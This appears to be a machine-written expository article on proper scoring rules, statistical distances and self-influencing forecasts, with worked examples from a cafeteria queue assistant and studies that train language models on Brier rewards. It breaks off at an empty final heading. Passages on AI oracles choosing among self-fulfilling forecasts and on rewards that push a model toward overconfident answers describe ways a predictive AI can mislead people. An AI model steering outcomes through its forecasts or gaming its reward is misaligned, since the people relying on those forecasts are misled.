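# Statistical distance and proper scoring rules as training objectives for predictive AI assistants

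## Forecasts that people act on, and the basic terms

A predictive assistant is a program that publishes forecasts to the people whose behaviour it forecasts. Examples are navigation apps that display expected traffic and websites that display how full a swimming pool will be in the afternoon. People use the forecast to choose a road or a time to swim. Their choices make up the traffic or the crowd, so the forecast is one of the causes of the outcome.

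Anyone who trains such a program has to choose a quantity to minimize. It could be a statistical distance, which measures how far the published probabilities are from the probabilities that result, or a proper score, which grades each forecast against the outcome that followed. Both lead to the same forecast for tomorrow's rain, but they can lead to different forecasts when people act on what they read and so affect the outcome.

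In *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory*, Geiger, Besserve and colleagues (2018) developed a theory of such assistants and tried one in a campus cafeteria with around 400 users a day. A web app showed the expected queue length at 18 points in time, and users picked an arrival time that suited them. Their choices determined the actual queue, which could differ from the forecast. For example, if everyone believes a forecast of a long queue at noon, the cafeteria may be empty at noon and fill up at 1pm.

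### Grading a forecast

A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 1, such as 30% for a long queue and 70% for a short one. A *forecast* is the distribution that the assistant publishes. A point forecast instead gives a single number, such as 25 people in the queue. The *outcome distribution* is the set of true probabilities after the forecast is published. If a forecast of 30% for a long queue attracts more people and raises the true chance of a long queue to 50%, the outcome distribution is 50% long and 50% short.

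A *statistical distance* measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. With two outcomes, the simplest choice is the absolute difference between the distributions' probabilities for either outcome, which in the example is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A statistical distance need not be symmetric, so the distance from the forecast to the outcome distribution can differ from the distance in the other direction.

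Nobody observes an outcome distribution, though, only a single outcome, such as a long or short queue on a given day. Weather forecasters had argued about a similar problem for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to grade probabilities against single events. He worried that forecasters would find it easier to study the grading system than the weather, and he wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He chose the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of rain and y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not.

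Brier's worked example has ten occasions, with rain on three of them. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another, and so writes the same thing every time, does best by writing 30%, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Writing 20% every time costs 0.22. Flatly predicting no rain, which is the more common outcome, costs 0.30. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles all these figures.)

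A loss like this is called a *proper score*. It is computed from the forecast and one observed outcome, and its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution attains that minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the idea. Their other standard example is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. Lower is better for both scores. Some works, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the sign, so the forecaster maximises the score instead.

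Even a correct forecast has an expected loss of 0.21 in Brier's example. The expected loss when the forecast equals the true distribution is called the *entropy*, and it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Under the squared error, it is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Forecasting 20% adds another 0.01, which is the score's *divergence*, a statistical distance between the forecast and the true distribution.

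All this assumes that the true distribution does not depend on the forecast, an assumption that holds for rain but not for queues.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

A *performative forecast* is a forecast that influences the outcome it predicts. The *response function* f describes the influence: if the assistant issues forecast p, the outcome distribution is f(p). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers take into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. They write the probability of a run as

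f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A published forecast of 30% then leads to a run with probability 24.6%, and a published forecast of 80% leads to one with probability 82.1%, so both are wrong once published. Three forecasts are still correct after publication: 10%, 60% and 90%.

Each of those three is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, a forecast p with f(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point of f. The term is broader here than in everyday use, where a self-fulfilling prophecy makes itself come true. A correct weather forecast also satisfies f(p) = p, trivially, because f has the same value whatever anyone publishes. A self-fulfilling forecast can exist even when a crowd does the opposite of what it reads. Suppose that publishing probability p for a crowded noon makes noon crowded with probability 1 − p. Then one half is the only correct forecast.

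Economists studied this question long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, responded to this argument for market prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year for election forecasts, where voters may shift toward the predicted winner or the underdog. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because nobody hears them, from public ones. They concluded that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome stays within bounds and the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

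A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public believes the forecast, and so may never learn which forecast is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist, including in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. A cafeteria assistant starts with no information about f and has to learn from how users react each day.

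People do react to forecasts, sometimes in ways that make the forecasts more accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports a 2026 experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants took two boxes more often. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would have thought the AI was getting better at predicting.

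AI safety researchers encountered this problem through the idea of an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Oesterheld and colleagues start from this proposal because proper scores seem a natural training objective for such a system. But people read an oracle's answers, and their reactions can change the outcome it predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which advocates a non-agentic "Scientist AI", concedes that where several self-fulfilling predictions exist, even a purely predictive system in effect chooses among them. In the bank example, its choice of forecast determines whether the chance of a run is 10% or 90%.

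Two papers from 2026 handle that choice differently. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that the oracle report a set of values, so that it never has to pick one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the predictor unchanged and has a surrounding program make the selection using explicit, audited criteria. Both assume that the forecast will have an influence, which seems right for anything people consult before acting.

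### Two users and one cafeteria

Whether a forecast remains accurate once people have read it depends on what the readers want. Game theory provides terms for describing this. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two users who can each go to the cafeteria at noon or at 1pm. Each wants to avoid the other, because of the queue, and each would rather eat at noon. In the table, the first number in each cell is user 1's payoff and the second is user 2's.

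| | User 2 goes at noon | User 2 goes at 1pm |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 goes at noon** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **User 1 goes at 1pm** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a user the highest expected payoff, given what that user expects the others to do. If user 1 expects user 2 at noon, the best response is 1pm, which has a payoff of 1, compared with 0 for noon.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the first, user 1 goes at noon and user 2 goes at 1pm; in the second, they swap. In the first equilibrium, user 1 gets 2 and would get 0 by moving to 1pm, while user 2 gets 1 and would get 0 by moving to noon. User 2 might prefer the second equilibrium but cannot reach it alone. Both going at noon is not an equilibrium, since either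 user could move to 1pm and get 1.

Both equilibria are also *strict*, meaning that any player who switched alone would do worse. If eating at 1pm had a payoff of 0 even with no queue, the user who went at 1pm would do equally well at noon, so the pair of choices would still be a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one.

Real users know things about their own day that others do not. Suppose each player has a private signal and a strategy, which is a rule that turns the signal into a choice. The strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better on average with a different rule, given their signal and everyone else's rules. A user might go at noon on most days and at 1pm when a morning meeting overruns. The others cannot see the meeting, but they know how often it overruns and plan around that.

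Forecasts affect what users do when they rely on the assistant to predict each other's choices instead of working them out themselves. Suppose the assistant forecasts with certainty that user 1 will go at noon and user 2 at 1pm. Each user best-responds to the forecast for the other, and so does what the assistant forecast. If the assistant instead forecasts that both will go at noon, both go at 1pm, queue together and get 0 each.

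### What the assistant should aim at

The general setting in Geiger and colleagues' paper has the same structure but more components. The assistant uses public information, such as the day of the week, to produce a forecast by a rule that they call its policy, π. Each user combines the forecast with a private signal and takes the slot that would be best if the forecast were right. These choices, together with circumstances that nobody observes directly, produce a public outcome such as the queue. The assistant records the outcome but not the users' preferences or satisfaction. Geiger and colleagues admit that assuming users trust the forecast perfectly is a simplification, and they defend it as a first step.

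They then give the assistant two possible objectives. One is accuracy, which they write as a loss:

L(π) = E[ d( P(Y | V), π(V) ) ].

V is the public information, π(V) is the forecast based on it, and P(Y | V) is the outcome distribution when users respond to that forecast. The loss is the average over days, written E, of the distance between π(V) and P(Y | V), where d is any fixed statistical distance. Suppose half the days are Mondays, when the forecast chance of a long queue is 30% and the true chance is 50%, and half are Fridays, when both are 60%. With the absolute difference as d, the loss is (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. A loss of zero means that the forecast is self-fulfilling in practically every situation that occurs.

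The other objective is that the users' behaviour should be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game without an assistant, in which users know one another's payoff functions and do all the reasoning themselves. Behaviour either meets this objective or does not. In the two-user game, either pure equilibrium would meet it, although user 1 is better off in one and user 2 in the other.

The designer uses accuracy as a proxy for equilibrium because checking for equilibrium requires knowing what each person wanted from lunch, which records of queues do not show. For much the same reason, Geiger and colleagues do not train the assistant on users' welfare, which the behavioural data do not reveal. This proxy is useful only if accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium, and Geiger and colleagues prove that a loss of zero does so under certain conditions on what users know and care about.

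They describe accuracy as directly measurable, which is true of a forecast's error on a particular day. But the loss above compares the forecast with a whole distribution, and we observe only one draw from it each day. Whether an assistant can be trained on this objective therefore depends a good deal on which distance is used for d.

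## Choosing a distance that can be trained from observed outcomes

For some statistical distances, the designer can compute a loss from the single outcome seen each day, and lowering the average loss also lowers the distance. For others, including the absolute difference, the same procedure trains the assistant to publish wrong forecasts.

The contrast is easiest to see when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, so we assume that for now. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

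### Expected loss is divergence plus entropy

Let p be the forecast probability of a long queue and q the true probability. The Brier loss is (1 − p)² on a day with a long queue and p² on any other day, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the divergence of the Brier score and is zero only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) is the entropy. If q = 0.7, the entropy is 0.21, and a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from the error in the forecast. Training changes p but not q, so anything that lowers the expected loss lowers (p − q)² by the same amount.

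The logarithmic score splits in the same way. Its loss is −ln p when the queue is long and −ln(1 − p) when it is short, and the expected loss is the sum of two parts:

- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p));
- the Shannon entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The Shannon entropy at q = 0.7 is 0.611. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence is the difference, 0.082.

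For any other score, write S(p, q) for the expected loss of forecast p when the truth is q. Then

S(p, q) = [S(p, q) − S(q, q)] + S(q, q).

The bracket is the divergence and S(q, q) is the entropy. The equation holds for any loss, since it only subtracts a term and adds it back. But when the score is strictly proper, the bracket is never negative and is zero only at p = q, so it is a statistical distance. The entropy does not contain p, so it stays constant during training as long as the forecast does not influence q.

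Geiger and colleagues' accuracy loss L(π) averages the distance over all the forecasts an assistant makes in different situations. If the distance is the divergence of a proper score, L(π) is the average expected score minus the average entropy. Suppose the true chance of a long queue is 50% on Mondays and 60% on Fridays, regardless of the forecast, and the assistant publishes 30% and 60%. Its expected Brier losses are 0.29 and 0.24, which average 0.265. The average entropy is 0.245, so L(π) is 0.02.

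Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that only proper scores can do this job. If an assistant gets the lowest average loss by publishing the true distribution in each situation, however the available information relates to the outcome, then the loss is a proper score.

The designer can minimise the distance without knowing its value. An average Brier loss of 0.25, for example, could come from perfect forecasts of a fair coin or from 50% forecasts of something that happens 70% of the time. But if two assistants forecast the same days, the difference between their average scores estimates the difference between their distances, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels out.

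### Every proper score comes from a curve

The entropy can be plotted as a curve against the true probability q. For the Brier score, the curve is an arch, q(1 − q), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The expected loss of a fixed forecast, such as 0.9, is a straight line on the same plot, because it is q times one constant plus (1 − q) times another. The line falls from 0.81 at q = 0, where a long queue never happens, to 0.01 at q = 1.

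At q = 0.9 the forecast is correct, so its expected loss equals the entropy and the line meets the arch. Everywhere else the line lies above the arch, because a wrong forecast has a higher expected loss than the correct one. The line is therefore tangent to the arch, and the divergence is the vertical gap between them. At q = 0.7 the line is at 0.25 and the arch is at 0.21, so the divergence is 0.04.

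The construction also works in reverse. Take any arch-shaped curve H, or more precisely any *concave* one, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never rises above it. Draw the tangent at p and read off its heights at the two ends of the graph. Those heights are the losses of a proper score:

- if the event happens, H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p);
- if it does not, H(p) − pH′(p).

Here H′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. With H(p) = p(1 − p), the slope is 1 − 2p and the two losses simplify to (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score again. With the Shannon entropy, the losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p).

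McCarthy and Savage found this characterisation for finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version: apart from a technical condition on infinite values, a score is proper exactly when it comes from such a curve. With more than two outcomes, the arch becomes a dome and the tangent lines become planes. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign, so their curve is convex and its tangents lie below it.

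The score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. Along a straight stretch, different forecasts share a tangent and so have the same loss. For example, a designer might set the loss to 1 if the outcome with the higher forecast probability doesn't happen, and 0 if it does. The entropy curve is then two straight lines that meet at 50%. If the true chance is 70%, every forecast above 50% has an expected loss of 0.30. The score is still proper, because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability, but training an assistant on it doesn't favor a forecast of 70% over one of 99%.

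### Why absolute error trains the wrong forecast

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. With two outcomes it equals |p − q|. It is an attractive measure, partly because it limits how much users can lose by acting on a wrong forecast. Since q is unknown, the obvious way to train on it is to replace q with the observed outcome y, which is 1 for a long queue and 0 for a short one. The loss is then the absolute error |p − y|, and its expected value is

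q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

At q = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4p. The honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. An assistant that minimises this loss therefore forecasts a long queue with certainty, and its total variation distance from the truth is 0.3, whereas the honest forecast's is 0. In general, the best forecast under this loss is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when it is below.

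A different loss would not solve the problem, because of a property of divergences in *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006). The expected value of any loss computed from one outcome is linear in q. Subtracting the expected losses of two forecasts cancels the entropy and leaves the difference between their distances, so that difference must also be linear in q.

For forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 and a true probability q, the gap between the squared differences is (0.2 − q)² − (0.6 − q)² = 0.8q − 0.32, which is a straight line in q. The gap between the absolute differences, which equal total variation for a binary outcome, is −0.4 at q = 0 and 0.4 at q = 1. A straight line through those points would pass through 0 at q = 0.5, but the actual value is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any loss computed from single outcomes would give a straight line, so none can have total variation as its divergence.

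The Kullback–Leibler divergence passes the test only in one direction, when it averages over the true probabilities. If the forecast and the truth are swapped, the formula multiplies the forecast by ln q, where q is the true probability, so the difference between two forecasts' divergences is not linear in q.

The distances that pass are *Bregman divergences*, which measure the gap between a curve and its tangents. With these, the designer can use the observed outcome in place of the true probability. *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting* (2012) gives the identity that justifies this. The average divergence between the outcomes and a forecast equals the outcomes' average divergence from their own mean, plus the divergence between that mean and the forecast. The mean of a series of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so for a yes/no outcome this sum is again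 entropy plus distance. According to *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), Bregman divergences are, under mild conditions, the only losses for which the mean is always the best forecast. *Functional Bregman Divergence and Bayesian Estimation of Distributions* extends the result about means from lists of numbers to whole distributions.

If the same situation recurs often enough, a designer who cares about total variation can have the assistant record how often each outcome occurs and estimate q from the frequencies. The assistant can then compute total variation, or any other distance, using that estimate. This is hard when the weather, menu and exam timetable differ from day to day.

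The designer can also train on a proper score and get a small total variation as a result. With two outcomes, the Brier divergence is proportional to the square of the total variation, so both measures rank forecasts in the same order. With three outcomes, the rankings can differ. Suppose the true chances of a short, medium and long queue are 40%, 30% and 30%. A forecast of 60%, 20% and 20% has a total variation of 0.20 and a sum of squared errors of 0.060. A forecast of 58%, 12% and 30% has a lower total variation, 0.18, but a higher sum of squared errors, 0.065.

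For the logarithmic score, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.5, the bound is 0.203 and the actual total variation is 0.2. If the forecast is 0.9 instead, the total variation is still 0.2, but the bound is looser, at 0.28.

### Wasserstein distance and the energy score

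Another drawback of total variation for queues is that it does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If the queue is certain to have 20 people in it, a forecast of exactly 25 and a forecast of exactly 60 both have a total variation of 1 from the true distribution. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals 5 for the forecast of 25 and 40 for the forecast of 60.

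For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the Wasserstein distance is |p − q|, so it cannot be trained from single outcomes either. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) analyses the problem under *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard training method in machine learning. After each outcome, this method adjusts the forecast slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. With the absolute error, a long queue pushes the forecast up and a short queue pushes it down by the same amount. If 70% of queues are long, the average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 upward, whether the forecast is 0.1 or 0.9, so the forecast drifts to 1.

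The average push from the squared error is instead 2(q − p). At a forecast of 0.5 this is also 0.4 upward, but it shrinks to zero at 0.7 and points downward beyond that. Dawid shows that for proper scores in general, the pushes from individual outcomes average to zero at the true distribution.

Averaging several outcomes before each adjustment reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that when the true probability is 0.6 and each adjustment averages six outcomes, the forecast settles at two thirds. With a true probability of 0.9 and five outcomes per adjustment, the forecast still goes to 1.

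The damage also appeared on real data, in neural networks trained to predict a song's year, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 numerical features. Networks trained on the Wasserstein distance to single outcomes did markedly worse than those trained on other losses, even when tested on that same Wasserstein loss. Training on the *Cramér distance* gave the lowest Wasserstein test loss.

The Cramér distance compares *cumulative* probabilities, such as the chance of at most 10 people, at most 20 and so on. It squares the difference between the two distributions at every threshold and adds up the results. Like the Wasserstein distance, it is larger when the forecast puts probability further from the truth. But because of the squares, it is the divergence of a proper score, called the *continuous ranked probability score*:

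E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where y is the observed outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The *energy score* extends the formula to several quantities at once, such as the queue lengths at noon and at 1pm, by measuring straight-line distance between lists of numbers. It is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite average.

For a yes/no outcome, the first term of the formula is the absolute error |p − y| and the second is p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first gives (p − y)², the Brier score. This correction reverses the earlier result, so the honest forecast now has a lower expected loss than the forecast of certainty. At a true probability of 0.7, the honest forecast's expected loss falls from 0.42 to 0.21. The loss for the forecast of certainty stays at 0.30 because two draws from it never differ, which makes its second term zero.

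Statisticians have made the mistake of leaving out this correction. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a published criterion for choosing between predictive models that adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean. Suppose the queue is equally likely to have 10 or 30 people. Under this criterion, the honest forecast, which gives each number a 50% probability, has an expected loss of 200, while a forecast of exactly 20 people, which never happens, has a loss of 100. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the honest forecast has the lower expected loss, 5 compared with 10.

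### Choosing among the proper scores

The table compares the losses for a yes/no outcome whose true probability is 0.7. The last column applies when there are more than two outcomes with a natural order.

| Loss computed from one outcome | Distance the designer wants to reduce | Best forecast | Largest possible loss | Smaller loss for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.7 | infinite | no |
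| Brier score | squared difference | 0.7 | 1 | no |
| Energy score | Cramér or energy distance | 0.7 | 1 | yes |
| Absolute error | total variation | 1 | 1 | no |
| Wasserstein distance to the outcome | Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | yes |

Training with any of the three proper scores leads to the true distribution if the assistant can represent it and has enough data. Real assistants fall short of this, so the choice of score determines which errors they make. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same Brier divergence, 0.04, but their Kullback–Leibler divergences are 0.08 and 0.15, so 0.5 is better under the logarithmic score. If the choice is between 0.5 and 0.88, then 0.88 is better under the Brier score, but 0.5 is still better under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data.

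The reason is how sharply the entropy curve bends. *Supervised Learning* (2020) expresses a Bregman divergence as the squared error times half the curvature at some point between the forecast and the truth. For the Brier score, the curvature is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(c(1 − c)) at probability c, which is 4 at 0.5, about 4.8 at 0.7 and about 11 at 0.9. The logarithmic score's curve bends more between 0.7 and 0.9 than between 0.5 and 0.7, so the score penalizes an error towards certainty more than an equal error towards 0.5.

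The curvature can also be interpreted as the weight a score gives to different users' decisions. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's interpretation, in which a proper score adds up the losses of people facing yes/no decisions. Suppose each user brings a packed lunch if the chance of a long queue exceeds a personal threshold. When the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 90% misleads only those with thresholds between 70% and 90%. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%.

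Low thresholds make sense for people who can take an easy precaution against a disaster, such as moving their savings out of a bank that might fail. Suppose the true chance of failure is 1% and the assistant publishes 0.1%. The Brier divergence is 0.000081, the same as if it had published a 50.9% chance of heads for a fair coin. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.014, almost 90 times its value for the coin. Training on the Brier score therefore gives very little reward for correcting a tenfold error about a rare event, so the logarithmic score seems the better choice for such forecasts.

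The same sensitivity makes the logarithmic score harder to use. If an assistant publishes 0% for something that then happens, the loss is infinite, and so is its average over any number of days. A designer can limit the loss to about 6.9 by keeping every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%, but then the assistant can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. The Brier score needs no such limit. One advantage of the logarithmic score is that minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard method for fitting statistical models, which makes the best possible use of large samples under fairly mild conditions.

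For ordered outcomes, the energy score has the advantage of taking into account how far the predicted values are from the outcome. Suppose a queue can have 10, 20 or 30 people, and it turns out to have 30. One forecast gave 70% to 20 people and 30% to 30 people. Another gave 70% to 10 people and 30% to 30 people. Both have a logarithmic score of 1.2, because both gave 30% to what happened, and their Brier scores are also equal. The continuous ranked probability score, which is the energy score for a single numerical outcome, is 4.9 people for the first forecast and 9.8 people for the second, where lower is better.

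Not everyone considers this an advantage. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability assigned to what happened should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score with that property. Atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that take into account the distance between outcomes. They seem to be right for a cafeteria queue, because a user who expected 20 people and finds 30 has made a smaller mistake than one who expected 10. For a choice between three unrelated roads, there may be no meaningful distance.

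Another problem is that the logarithmic score uses a probability density for continuous quantities, and density has no upper limit. In a 2005 forecasting competition, the observations took only certain discrete values, so entrants could improve their scores by placing artificially high density on exactly those values. Queue lengths are whole numbers, so a designer who fits smooth densities to them could have the same problem. The designer can avoid this by assigning probabilities directly to the whole numbers or by using the energy score, which needs no density. The energy score can be estimated from random draws, so it suits models that generate possible futures without computing their probabilities.

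The energy score is less sensitive to errors in how quantities vary together. A forecast may have the right distribution for noon and the right one for 1pm but fail to reflect that a long queue at noon usually means a short one at 1pm. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the *variogram score*, which meteorologists designed to detect such errors by comparing the differences between pairs of quantities. It is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecast can get the best expected score without having the whole distribution right. Adding it to the energy score gives a strictly proper score that is more sensitive to these errors than the energy score alone.

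No choice of score guarantees accurate probabilities for extreme values. Waghmare and Ziegel report a result by Brehmer and Strokorb that holds for proper scores under weak conditions. For any distribution of a numerical outcome, there is another with an arbitrarily small divergence from it but a different tail, meaning that its probabilities for extreme values shrink at a different rate. An assistant could therefore have an almost perfect average score for the size of bank losses and still be badly wrong about the largest ones.

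## Training language models to forecast with proper scores

Language models are an obvious basis for a predictive assistant because they can read the news and explain their forecasts. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text using the logarithmic score, which is a proper score. They can then ask it for probabilities of real events and grade them, once the outcomes are known, with the logarithmic score or the Brier score, which is also proper.

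### The logarithmic score in pretraining

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the loss at each position is the logarithmic score of the model's forecast for the next token. If 70% of the texts that begin "The queue at noon was" continue with "long", the expected loss is lowest when the model gives "long" a probability of 70%.

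That probability describes texts, though, and people may write about a queue mainly when it is long. Pretraining also doesn't check the probabilities a model writes out against real outcomes. If the model completes "The chance of a long queue is" with "70%", the loss depends only on the words that follow in the training text.

### One training step with a Brier reward

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Developers usually train models on maths and coding with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For uncertain events, this reward has the same fault as the absolute error. If the true chance of a long queue is 70%, the model gets the highest average reward by answering "long" every time.

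*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple correction, which is to subtract from the reward the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The average update then follows the gradient of the Brier score. In most forecasting experiments, the model instead writes its probability as a number at the end of its response, and the reward is minus the Brier loss of that number.

Many of them use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. One training step on a past cafeteria day could go as follows.

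1. The program gives the model the question "Will the noon queue be long?" and information from before that day.
2. The model writes four responses. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the responses differ, and they end in forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.
3. The program looks up what happened. The queue was long, so the rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward, −0.075, from each. The results, −0.085, −0.015, 0.035 and 0.065, are the responses' *advantages*.
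5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the tokens in responses with positive advantages become more likely and those in the other responses less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

This step moves the model towards 90%. After a short queue, the advantages would have been 0.215, 0.085, −0.065 and −0.235, and the step would have moved the model towards 60%. If 70% of such queues are long, the advantages average 0.005, 0.015, 0.005 and −0.025, so over many similar days the honest forecast of 70% gains the most. Training also makes the reasoning that came before that forecast more likely, so the model can learn better ways to forecast.

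### Three experiments

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They collected 10,000 such questions and got their best results by adding 100,000 generated by a program. The model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and output a probability. The reward was minus the Brier loss, or −1 if the response contained no readable probability. They trained on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because in a second pass the model would already have been trained on the outcomes.

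Turtel and colleagues tested the models on 1,265 later questions, measuring both Brier loss and *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, across bins of forecasts (usually ten), between the mean forecast in a bin and the share of its events that happened. Training lowered both the Brier loss and the calibration error, and the best version, which combined seven forecasts for each question, had a lower Brier loss than OpenAI's much larger o1 model. A version trained with a modified GRPO did almost as well, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that the result suggests but does not establish that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model. Market prices were still far more accurate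 than any of the models.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, where the uncertain event was whether the model's own answer was right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. The other version also stated its confidence, and they subtracted the Brier loss of that confidence from its reward. The two versions were about equally accurate, but the calibration error was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

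The improvement was smaller on six sets of questions unlike those in training. The calibration error on these sets was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. An error of 0.21 is still large for anyone who relies on the stated probability.

The newest of the three experiments, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 Polymarket events that all took place after the model's release. The model searched a news archive at several dates before each event and made a forecast at each date. On 230 test events from March to May 2026, its Brier loss fell to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model that scored 0.624 with the same search tools.

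| Experiment | Forecaster | Correct answers | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | model before training | – | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | after training, seven forecasts combined | – | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI o1 | – | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Polymarket prices | – | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Damani and colleagues | model before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
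| | reward for correctness and Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Ye and colleagues | model before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | – |
| | after training | 50.5% | 0.626 | – |

The Brier losses in the last two rows are not comparable with the others. Many of the events had more than two possible outcomes, and Ye and colleagues added up the squared errors over all the outcomes of each event, so the loss can be as high as 2. A forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

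Ye and colleagues also divide the divergence of such a forecaster into the loss from not finding the relevant articles and the loss from misjudging what the articles imply. To estimate each part, they swapped the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower. When the same model read the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's, its loss fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better probabilities for the same evidence, which a proper score directly rewards.

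### Models that choose what to be graded on

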